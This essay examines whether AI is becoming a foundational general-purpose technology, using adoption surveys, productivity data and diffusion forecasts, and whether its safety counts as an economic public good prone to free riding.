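# AI as a ubiquitous foundational technology, and its safety as a public good

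## What do "foundational technology" and "public good" mean?

Many economists, governments and technology companies expect most of the economy to come to depend on artificial intelligence (AI), as it already does on electricity and software. Some researchers argue that if this happens, AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, becomes a *public good*. Economists use this term for things such as street lighting and national defence, which benefit everybody within reach whether or not they have paid, and which markets therefore tend to undersupply. The argument draws on two literatures that developed separately, one on how technologies spread and one on what governments should pay for, and both use everyday words in narrow senses.

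### Technologies that other things rest on

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg popularized the term *general-purpose technology* in a 1992 working paper, which a journal published in 1995. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues apply the usual three-part test to present-day AI. In their version, people must adopt the technology widely, it must keep improving, and it must lead to further inventions by those who use it.

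Electric motors show how the third part works. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove the machines, so those that needed the most power had to stand nearest to it. Giving each machine its own small motor let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. This new layout, together with better machine tools, made Henry Ford's assembly line possible.

The factory example comes from *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, in which Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey use a stricter list of six characteristics. They deliberately leave productivity out of the definition. Lasers qualify because shops, hospitals and astronomers all use them and many later inventions could not exist without them. Yet lasers fitted into the existing economy and never caused the upheaval that electricity did. So a technology can be general-purpose without producing a boom. Being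 general-purpose is also a matter of degree. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but Bekar and colleagues see no definite point in between when it became one. Whether AI qualifies will probably be just as unclear while it is still developing.

Economists dispute the criterion on the list that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes, to the point that without it "the whole system would not work". *Economic Impacts of Deployments of Major Infrastructure*, from the University of Warwick, rejects this test because nearly every technology has substitutes of some kind. Even electricity competed with gas for the household market in the 1930s. This objection to the definition seems right, but the same history also shows how dependence builds up. A household that used gas for cooking and lighting could still do both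 during a power cut, but nothing could now replace electricity for running computers or the internet.

A foundational technology is a general-purpose technology on which other essential systems have come to depend, so that its failure stops them too. People often use the term more loosely. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* calls AI "a foundational technology" because it is speeding up other sciences and could transform societies as electricity and the internet did. Those reasons concern AI's reach and potential, but they don't show that other essential systems depend on it.

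Legal scholarship on infrastructure helps to pin it down. Frischmann (2005), in *An Economic Theory of Infrastructure and Commons Management*, counts a resource as infrastructure on three conditions: many people can use it at once without getting in each other's way; they want it mainly as an input to something else; and that something else covers a wide range of goods, including ones that nobody sells. Roads, telephone networks and electricity grids pass, and so, perhaps surprisingly, do lakes and ideas. Driving with the windows down is pleasant, but most of a road's value lies in the trade, work and recreation that go on at its ends. What users pay for access is therefore a poor guide to what society gets out of the road, and by the same reasoning a poor guide to what society loses when it fails. (The second half of that sentence extends the theory. Frischmann himself uses it to argue for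 open access.)

### Four kinds of good

For most real infrastructure, the first of those conditions holds only up to a point. A motorway has room for one more car at night but not at rush hour. Economists call a good *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if somebody can keep people away from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates both properties with two neighbours, Bob and Sally. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally can't eat it. Bob can fence his land, but if he pays for a streetlight, he can't stop Sally from walking in its light. A good can have both properties, either one, or neither, which gives four kinds of good.

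| | Owner can shut others out | Nobody can shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a bag of rice | Common good: fish in the sea |
| **One person's use leaves just as much for others** | Club good: a film in a cinema | Public good: a streetlight |

Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces this scheme to Richard Musgrave, who first combined the two tests in 1969 and published the four-way table with Peggy Musgrave in 1973. Textbooks tend to credit the economist Paul Samuelson, but his 1954 definition used only rivalry. The difference still matters because plenty of knowledge counts as a public good under Samuelson's definition but not Musgrave's. Any number of companies can use the same testing method without using it up, but the company that invented it can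 keep it secret or patent it.

A good's place in the table can also change, because it depends as much on law and technology as on the good itself. Radio was a public good until digital technology gave broadcasters an easy way to stop people tuning in. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the state prosecutes thieves.

Calling something a "public good" doesn't mean that it benefits the public or that the public owns it. Bread benefits the public, but it is a private good. A state-owned motorway with toll gates isn't a public good either, because drivers who don't pay can't use it, while a commercial station's old analogue signal was a public good despite being privately owned. Even specialists seem to switch between meanings. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues write in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that the label would imply that safety knowledge and practices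 "be universally accessible". Whether an owner can keep people out is a question of fact. Calling something a public good doesn't settle the policy question of whether the owner ought to let them in.

### How much to provide, and who pays

Samuelson's lasting contribution was a rule for how much of a public good to provide. He set it out in a paper that, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*, points out, took up just two and a half pages. With bread, each buyer goes on buying until one more loaf is worth no more to them than it costs, and only that buyer's benefit counts, since nobody else eats the loaf. One more streetlight serves the whole street at once, so everybody's benefit counts. The rule is to provide more until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost:

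MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is what the first person would pay for one more unit, n is the number of people who benefit, and MC is what that unit costs to produce.

Suppose five AI companies could all use the results of a safety project, such as a set of tests that catches a dangerous fault. The project costs 10 and is worth 4 to each company, or 20 in total, so it should go ahead. A second round of tests would cost another 10 and be worth 2.5 to each company, or 12.5 in total, so it should go ahead too. A third round would also cost 10 but be worth only 1.5 to each company, or 7.5 in total, so the spending should stop after the second round.

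Left to themselves, the companies may not pay for even the first round. A company that pays the whole bill loses 6. If all five split it, each gains 2, but each would gain more by letting the other four pay.

| Companies splitting the cost | Net gain to each that pays | Net gain to each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

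In any row, a paying company gains by dropping out if the rest keep paying. This is *free riding*, enjoying a benefit that others pay for. If all five companies reason this way, nobody pays, and they lose a benefit of 20 to save 10. Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear statement of this argument in English in a long footnote that Musgrave published in 1939.

Musgrave's footnote was about groups so large that one person's withdrawal makes no noticeable difference. The table has only five companies, and it assumes that the others keep paying whatever one company does. If three of the companies sign a contract that lapses unless all three pay, each of them is comparing 0.67 with nothing, and the project goes ahead with two free riders. The hard part is agreeing which two companies won't pay. Lecture notes from UC San Diego say that small groups overcome free riding more easily because they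 are easier to organise and each member's contribution has a bigger effect. The five-company example therefore shows why a public good may go unprovided, but not that it must.

If whoever runs the project can instead withhold the tests from companies that don't pay, the tests become a club good, and an ordinary business can sell them. A company that values the tests at 4 will buy them at a price of 2 rather than go without. But a sixth, smaller company that values them at only 1 won't pay 2, so it is left out even though including it would cost nothing.

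The outcome changes again if one company has much more at stake than the rest. If the first round is worth 12 to the largest company and 4 to each of the other four, the largest pays the whole cost of 10, gains 2, and the others free-ride. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might play that role for AI safety. But a privileged group may well get too little of the good, because the largest member stops paying when its own benefit falls below the cost. If the second round is worth 7 to the largest company and 2.5 to each of the others, the group would gain 17 for a cost of 10, but the largest company still won't pay for it.

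These sums count only what the tests are worth to AI companies. When an untested system fails and hurts strangers, that harm is an *externality*, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. Factory smoke is the standard example of a harmful externality, and a beekeeper's bees pollinating the orchard next door are the standard example of a helpful one. Every public good creates helpful externalities, but many externalities don't involve a public good.

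The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose the tests were worth only 1.5 to each of the five companies and 20 to everyone else. Together the companies would gain 7.5 from a project that costs 10, so they would turn it down even if they stopped free riding on one another. Someone has to make the public's 20 count in the decision, whether by paying for the tests, requiring them, or making companies liable for the damage.

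### From safety to the claim about it

AI safety covers harm from accidents, from misuse, and from systems that act against their operators' intentions. *AI security* is the part of AI safety that protects AI systems from attackers and other systems from attacks made with AI. Stanford University gives examples of both an accidental fault and an attack. In the first, a professor asked an AI system for ten of her publications and got five real ones and five invented ones. In the second, an attacker changes a few pixels in an image of a stop sign, too slightly for the eye to notice, and can make a system read it as a yield sign. Publishing the fix for an accidental fault helps everyone, but publishing the details of an unfixed weakness also helps attackers. Some security knowledge may therefore be deliberately shared only within a club.

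The case for treating AI safety as a public good, which some advocates extend to the whole world, is that AI will be everywhere, so people should provide for its safety collectively. This means through some arrangement that pools money or binds many parties, whether a government, an industry body or a group of states runs it. The main economic argument, as Blomquist and colleagues state it, is that markets may provide too little safety because companies bear the costs of safety measures themselves but cannot capture all of the benefits.

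AI being a ubiquitous foundational technology doesn't by itself make its safety a public good. Electricity is also ubiquitous and foundational, yet suppliers meter it and cut off customers who don't pay. Ubiquity increases n, the number of people whose benefits are added up in Samuelson's sum. As more people come to rely on AI, more of them gain from the same safety test, so the right amount to spend goes up. But each person's share of the total gain shrinks, and so does their reason to pay. This reasoning applies only where the safety work is non-rival and hard to withhold from people who don't pay, and where AI companies don't already have enough reason of their own to do it.

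## How far has AI spread, and does it behave like a general-purpose technology?

AI keeps improving, which easily meets one part of the three-part test for a general-purpose technology. The evidence on the other two parts is weaker. Firms in many sectors use AI, but most use it for only a few things, and there are few clear examples of users building further inventions on it. The adoption figures need particular care, because estimates from surveys of the United States in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%.

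### Why the adoption figures disagree

The US Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys. It samples about 1.2 million non-farm businesses with employees and asks each one every 12 weeks whether it used AI in the past two weeks. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added detailed questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found from these replies that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or customer service. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

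AI adoption rates can all be correct and still differ widely, depending on whether they count firms, weight firms by employment, or count individual users. Suppose ten firms have 100 employees between them. One firm has 91 employees and uses AI, while the other nine have one employee each and don't. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that uses it. If 20 people at the large firm use AI themselves, 20% of workers are users.

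The American economy is lopsided in the same way. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of these large firms used AI in spring 2026, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees.

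| What the survey counted | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Employees at firms that used AI, from the same survey | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | Bonney and colleagues |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for work daily | Nov 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Workers at firms that use AI, according to senior executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |

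(Generative AI is the kind that produces text, images or code, such as ChatGPT. About half the population used it outside work.)

Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they sample and count different things, but that can't be the whole explanation. The 32% and the 78% are both shares of employees who work at firms that use AI, so a gap of 46 percentage points remains after the weighting. Some of that gap may come from who answers the surveys. Executives may know more about their firms' use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, where about one in ten respondents answers "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

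The Census figures are also hard to reconcile with workers' own reports. Bonney and colleagues found that 41% of employees work at firms where any staff use generative AI, but the household survey in Allen's note found that 41% of workers use it personally. The two surveys don't cover exactly the same people, but both figures could be right only if nearly everybody at those firms used it. A New York Fed survey quoted in Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* found that a small share of workers tends to account for most of the use. Many people who fill in the Census form probably don't know about their colleagues' chatbot use, or don't count it. If so, 18% understates the share of firms where somebody uses AI, though it may be a fair estimate of the share that consider AI part of how they operate.

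Changes in survey wording make the trend harder to see. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI only "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any business function", and reported use in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* had used data from the old question to estimate that employment-weighted AI use had slipped to 11%, and took this as a sign of weak demand. Reported use has since risen under the new question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that 22% of US firms used AI by the end of July 2026, up four points since the start of the year. But the Bureau found no significant change between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, which make up most American firms.

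Adoption in Europe has followed a similar pattern. In *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (2026), Hazan reports that the share of European firms using AI rose from 8.7% to 20% in two years. The share reached 52% among large firms and 17% among small ones, and the member states with the highest adoption had about ten times the rate of those with the lowest.

### Is a fifth of firms a lot?

Past technologies often took longer to spread. The Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, notes that electricity supplied 9% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1909 and 53% in 1929. Workers are taking up generative AI about as fast as they took up personal computers in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption*. AI could therefore become ubiquitous even if adoption is low today, but this isn't certain. The first industrial robot went into service in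 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of American manufacturing plants used robots.

The number of ways each firm uses AI may be more informative than the number of firms using it. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Bureau listed. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52% of adopters, followed by strategy at 45% and information technology at 41%. Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common, as Bonney and colleagues found. Where employees used generative AI, writing or editing was by far the most common task. Tran notes that about half of the firms using AI didn't appear to use it for any of the tasks on the Bureau's list, and interprets this as a sign that they are still experimenting.

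Use also varies between sectors. In May 2026, about 40% of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. People are poor judges of how widely a new technology will apply, and a factory owner in 1890 might have said the same about electric motors. But if these firms are right, AI has less reach than electricity.

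### Improvement

AI keeps improving, so researchers keep having to write harder tests for it. Baily and colleagues note that generative AI has matched human performance on one task after another, including competition-level mathematics. Programming tools show the same progress in everyday use. Early assistants suggested lines of code, but a programmer can now give a whole task to an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and changes files and runs tests by itself.

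Better test scores don't necessarily make an economy more productive, because a developer can buy them by spending more on computing. Baily and colleagues therefore look for cases where the same money buys more:

- Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.
- In 2007 a $349 graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI, performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024 a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion. The price of a given amount of computing had fallen by a factor of nearly 60.
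- Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, produced roughly four times as much text a second as earlier models for a similar amount of power.

These gains multiply each other because better algorithms also run on cheaper chips. They are the strongest evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology.

### Further inventions

The third part of the test matters most for growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb and the dynamo. The light bulb made people more productive as it spread, but the gains stopped growing once everybody had one. The dynamo led to other inventions, so growth continued for much longer. The paper adds a third possibility, the microscope, which represents inventions that make research more productive.

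Baily and colleagues' main examples of further inventions are coding assistants, AI agents, Nvidia's software for putting AI into robots, and ChatGPT, which gave ordinary people an easy way to use OpenAI's models. Most of these came from companies that make AI or the chips it runs on, whereas the new factory layouts came from the owners who bought electric motors. Baily and colleagues call it an open question whether firms will reorganise in this way for AI. They cite Bresnahan, who observed that earlier kinds of AI spread mostly in firms that had been digital from the start and had the least to rearrange.

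They describe the evidence that AI is improving research as "suggestive", and some of it is weaker than that. An index of American AI patents rose by about 50%, but it began climbing in 2018 and had reached its new level by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. (Patents in the areas closest to generative AI, such as language and vision, rose further.) They also counted companies that mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" on conference calls, and found about 60 a quarter from 2023. But that count includes companies doing research on AI itself, which is little evidence that AI helps other research. Records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude show that scientists account for a much larger share of its use than of employment. It is still unclear whether Claude saves them time after they have checked its work.

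The same economists state their conclusion more strongly in one paper than in another. Their spring 2026 review finds "strong evidence" only that generative AI has the *potential* to be a general-purpose technology, while *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) says "emerging evidence" indicates that it is one. The more cautious claim fits their evidence better.

An OECD study, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), was similarly cautious. It reviewed the theory and early evidence, added some descriptive analysis, and concluded that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify". Its patent data for 2000 to 2023 cover more than 21 areas of application, including software (32,780 patents), life and medical sciences (5,994) and banking and finance (1,420), according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose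 technology*. This is decent evidence that inventors in many fields see a use for AI, but a patent doesn't show that the invention works or that anybody has bought it.

### The productivity record

If AI is already transforming the economy, the effect should eventually show up in productivity, the amount workers produce per hour. American productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% in the 2010s, according to *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026). If that continued for a decade, income per person would be about 7% higher than at the old rate. The boost is still smaller than the one from 1995 to 2004, when productivity grew by nearly 3% a year.

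Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still small when it began, but AI may be contributing now. To test this, he compared sectors and found that productivity had tended to accelerate more in those using more AI, though the link was too weak to rule out chance. Retail is an exception, since its productivity accelerated sharply even though few retailers use AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice".

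The latest figures don't settle the question either. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* reports that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter alone. But the Bureau also revised the second quarter's rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, a 0.7-point change as large as the whole acceleration economists are trying to explain.

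Hazan mentions a more hopeful calculation from *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025), which attributes half of American productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software and AI. But this figure combines AI with all other software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT. The paper also assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology when it estimates AI's future contribution, so that estimate can't be used to show that AI is one.

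### The productivity J-curve

Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggest why the gains from a general-purpose technology might be slow to appear. Firms first have to train staff and redesign how they work. This costs money immediately, but statisticians mostly don't count the result as something the firm has produced. Measured productivity therefore dips and later rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

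Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. In the second year, five of them stop producing units to reorganise the firm around AI. In the third year, they return to their usual work.

| Year | Recorded output if the reorganisation works | Recorded output if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 104 | 100 |

If those five employees had built an office building, statisticians would have counted it as output. They don't count reorganising the firm, so recorded productivity falls by 5%. If the reorganisation works, recorded productivity then rises by 9.5%, from 95 to 104, although the firm is only 4% more productive than when it started. The statistics therefore understate productivity at first and overstate its growth later.

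In the second year, you'd expect a delay from either a general-purpose technology or a disappointing one that firms were wasting money on, so the delay doesn't show which kind AI is. Syverson warns that even persistently slow growth wouldn't prove that AI has no effect, since earlier technologies' dips may have lasted well over a decade. That seems right, but it also lets people who expect great things from AI explain away almost any bad figures for years.

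Past technologies are a limited guide to whether AI will raise productivity, because economists study the ones that eventually paid off. Hazan recounts that electric dynamos arrived in the 1880s but raised American productivity noticeably only in the 1920s, and that office computers spread from the late 1970s but the boom came in 1995. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, whom Hazan also cites, adds that the computer boom lasted barely a decade and was largely confined to the United States. He blames institutions, such as burdensome regulation and the incentives facing academics, which more waiting wouldn't fix.

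Another, simpler explanation for the small gains so far is that people don't use AI very much. The executive survey behind the 78% figure was part of a study of about 6,000 firms in four countries. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese outlet @IT, reports that 89% of the firms saw no effect on productivity over three years, and that the executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. In a well-known experiment that Hazan describes, an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve 14% more problems an hour. If everybody got a 14% gain for an hour and a half of a 40-hour week, total output would rise by only about 0.5%. AI can therefore be quite useful and still have little effect on the statistics, even without a J-curve.

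### Being used and being depended on

None of this shows whether AI has become a *foundational* technology, one whose failure stops other essential systems. Tran reports that rural hospitals in Montana are training staff to use AI to find medical research and fill in paperwork. Hospitals are an essential service, but one that used AI this way wouldn't depend on it, because staff could do the paperwork themselves if the AI went down for a day.

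The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI, which doesn't show how they would cope without it. Surveys of small businesses give a slightly better idea. In August 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, who aren't typical of small-business owners generally. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes another survey, in which half of small-business workers used AI at work, but only 6% of those users had it run workflows with minimal human involvement.

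The US Chamber of Commerce asked small businesses more directly. Of those using AI, 78% said limiting their access would slow their growth and 75% said it would hurt their profits, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby group with an interest in showing that restrictions would be costly. Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that these businesses would have to close while AI was unavailable.

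It seems most firms would miss AI but could manage without it. Firms still use it least in production, distribution and sourcing, where a stoppage would most directly interrupt the supply of goods. Only about 2% of employers have cut jobs because of it, so most of the people who know how to do the work without AI still work there.

These surveys could understate dependence on AI in two ways, however. A shop that says it doesn't use AI may rely on a bank or software supplier that does. A survey of firms also counts a company that runs a payment network as one firm, the same as a bakery, even though thousands of other businesses would stop if its systems failed. If a few such companies relied on AI, an economy could depend on it while the adoption rate stayed low.

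Dependence on AI can also grow without any rise in adoption. If the Montana hospitals keep using AI for paperwork but stop employing enough people to do it by hand, an outage would leave paperwork undone that staff could previously have completed. An adoption survey would not show this change, because it would count the hospitals as AI users both before and after.

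## How fast and how deeply is AI expected to spread from here?

Forecasts of AI's spread differ by decades. Some researchers expect it to take about as long as electricity did, while some AI companies expect systems that do their own research to transform the economy within a few years. Others expect only approved users to get the strongest models and everyone else to get weaker ones. Still others expect AI to matter much less than investors hope. The adoption figures so far are compatible with all of these forecasts.

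### Extending the adoption curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few people adopt early, then adoption speeds up as prices fall and others see that the thing works, and finally it slows because hardly anybody is left to adopt. The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve:

share of adopters = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The ceiling is the share that eventually adopts, t₀ is the date when half of those have done so, and k sets the speed.

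If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of AI use (the number of firms that use AI divided by the number that don't) grow by the same percentage in every period. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in about eight months, so the odds rose by about 28%, from 0.22 (18/82) to 0.28 (22/78). At this rate, the odds would reach 1, meaning half of firms use AI, in another 40 months, or late 2029. They would reach 4, meaning four-fifths of firms use it, around mid-2033.

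These dates are much less certain than they look. Because of rounding alone, the true rise could be anywhere from three to five percentage points. Firms would reach 80% in early 2032 if the rise was five points, but not until early 2036 if it was three. Two data points also can't show that the curve is S-shaped. A straight line fits them equally well, and it reaches 50% in 2031.

The assumed ceiling matters even more. If half of today's non-users never decide that AI applies to them, the ceiling is about 60%. Each row below describes a logistic curve that passes through both 18% and 22%.

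| Assumed ceiling | Share of firms in late 2029 | Share of firms in mid-2033 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 44% | 56% |
| 40% | 36% | 40% |

So far the three curves are indistinguishable, and they will still be fairly close together in 2028.

OECD economists have made more careful projections with S-curves in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci et al., 2025). They put countries' adoption figures on a common basis, then considered three scenarios for the next ten years. In these scenarios, AI adds between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in countries such as the United States and Britain. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a lot of uncertainty remains even with better data and a better model.

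Curves of this kind don't measure how much firms use AI. A firm where one person asked a chatbot a question last week counts the same as a firm that runs on AI agents. Narayanan points out in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recently, a PwC workforce survey quoted in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* found that 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents.

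### Slow diffusion, as with electricity

The best-known case for a slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's effects will come gradually even if its capabilities improve rapidly, because the steps that follow are slower. Companies have to turn a capability into a useful product, and people have to learn to use it. Then organisations, and sometimes laws, have to change. This organisational and legal change is the hardest step to predict. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even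 though the downsides of not modernising it have become obvious.

They also distinguish making AI available from getting people to use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but it apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

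However, that last example also shows that adoption can speed up quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. People had been slow to adopt them partly because they had to pick them from a menu. OpenAI could fix that in a single release, but it can't redesign a hospital that way.

Electrification is the main precedent for slow diffusion. American factories first used electric motors in about 1883. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, and that it took roughly two more decades to reach half. By 1929 they made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery, according to Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*. (The Economic Innovation Group's lower figure for 1929, 53%, probably counts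 only electricity that factories bought from utilities.)

Factory owners had good reasons not to switch to electricity sooner. In 1891, steam was still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power, and an owner with a working steam system gained little by scrapping it. Many of those who did switch replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers then proposed giving each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually factories gave each machine its own motor.

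The productivity gains were large when they finally came. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put productivity growth in American manufacturing at more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Wyonch (2026), in *From Hype to Output*, thinks AI is still at a stage like the one when factories used a large electric motor to turn the old shaft. Firms are using AI to replace older tools without changing how they work, which usually brings only minor gains.

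An S-curve describes electrification well. A logistic curve through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919 reaches 78% in about 1928, a year before the date Devine gives. But a forecaster in 1899 would have had only the 1899 figure and wouldn't have known that electricity would become dominant.

On that curve, the odds of adoption doubled about every five years for electricity and are doubling in less than two for AI. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the electrical figures measure the share of machinery that motors could drive, while the AI figures count any use. Electricity would have appeared to spread faster if we had counted every factory with at least one motor or electric lamp.

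A better reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity is that an AI user needs only a web browser and gets improved versions automatically, whereas a factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it mostly makes the spread *feel* faster, because everybody now has to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it.

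The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a slow transformation could still be unlike any earlier one. I think this is a valid objection to the word "normal", but it doesn't affect the forecast about speed.

### Rapid spread through agents and automated research

People who expect AI to spread rapidly think it will do much of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI agents take over programming at a leading company, then AI research, and each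 generation of models builds a better one more quickly than the last. The project has since revised its dates.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* gives a less dramatic version, concluding that agents and automated research could transform society within years. It cites an OpenAI employee's claim that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months, while solar energy took about 40 years to fall as much. That is a company's own figure, but even a much smaller fall would remove cost as an obstacle for many users.

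Evidence on automated research is mixed. OpenAI has released 722 mathematical manuscripts with claimed answers to 377 open questions, as Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports. But mathematics is unusually favourable because software can check many proofs without an experiment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and companies have since released stronger models.

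Even fully automated research would speed up only part of the process. Suppose a new use of AI now takes 12 years to go from the laboratory to ordinary practice, and automation makes the research ten times faster. In the last column, agents also help build the product and train its users.

| Stage | Years now | With automated research | With agents helping too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop the capability | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
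| Build a product | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Learn to use it | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Change organisations and rules | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 11.1 | 8.1 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate where the two camps disagree. Getting from 12 years to two requires shortening the last stage too. This might happen because an agent can read the same emails and use the same software as an employee, so a firm can give it a job without reorganising. New firms could also build around AI from the start and take customers from those that don't change. Both routes are plausible in software or marketing, but less so where a regulator or public agency has to agree first.

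In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded the latter. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Surveys of experts don't settle the matter, partly because the answers depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so much of the 69-year gap presumably comes from the wording.

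### Weaker models for everyone, the strongest for a few

AI could also spread widely while access to its most capable versions stays limited. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved their models' strongest hacking abilities for approved users and gave everyone else weaker or more restricted versions. If companies or governments restrict other dangerous abilities in the same way, a survey might find that nearly every firm uses AI, even though only a few organisations have the most capable versions.

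The main argument for this forecast is that some abilities are too dangerous to sell to the public. The journalist Derek Thompson makes this argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Discussing the "normal technology" view, he accepts that AI's economic effects have looked ordinary so far. But he thinks its dangers are harder to foresee than those of earlier technologies, and could justify governments stopping companies from releasing some products.

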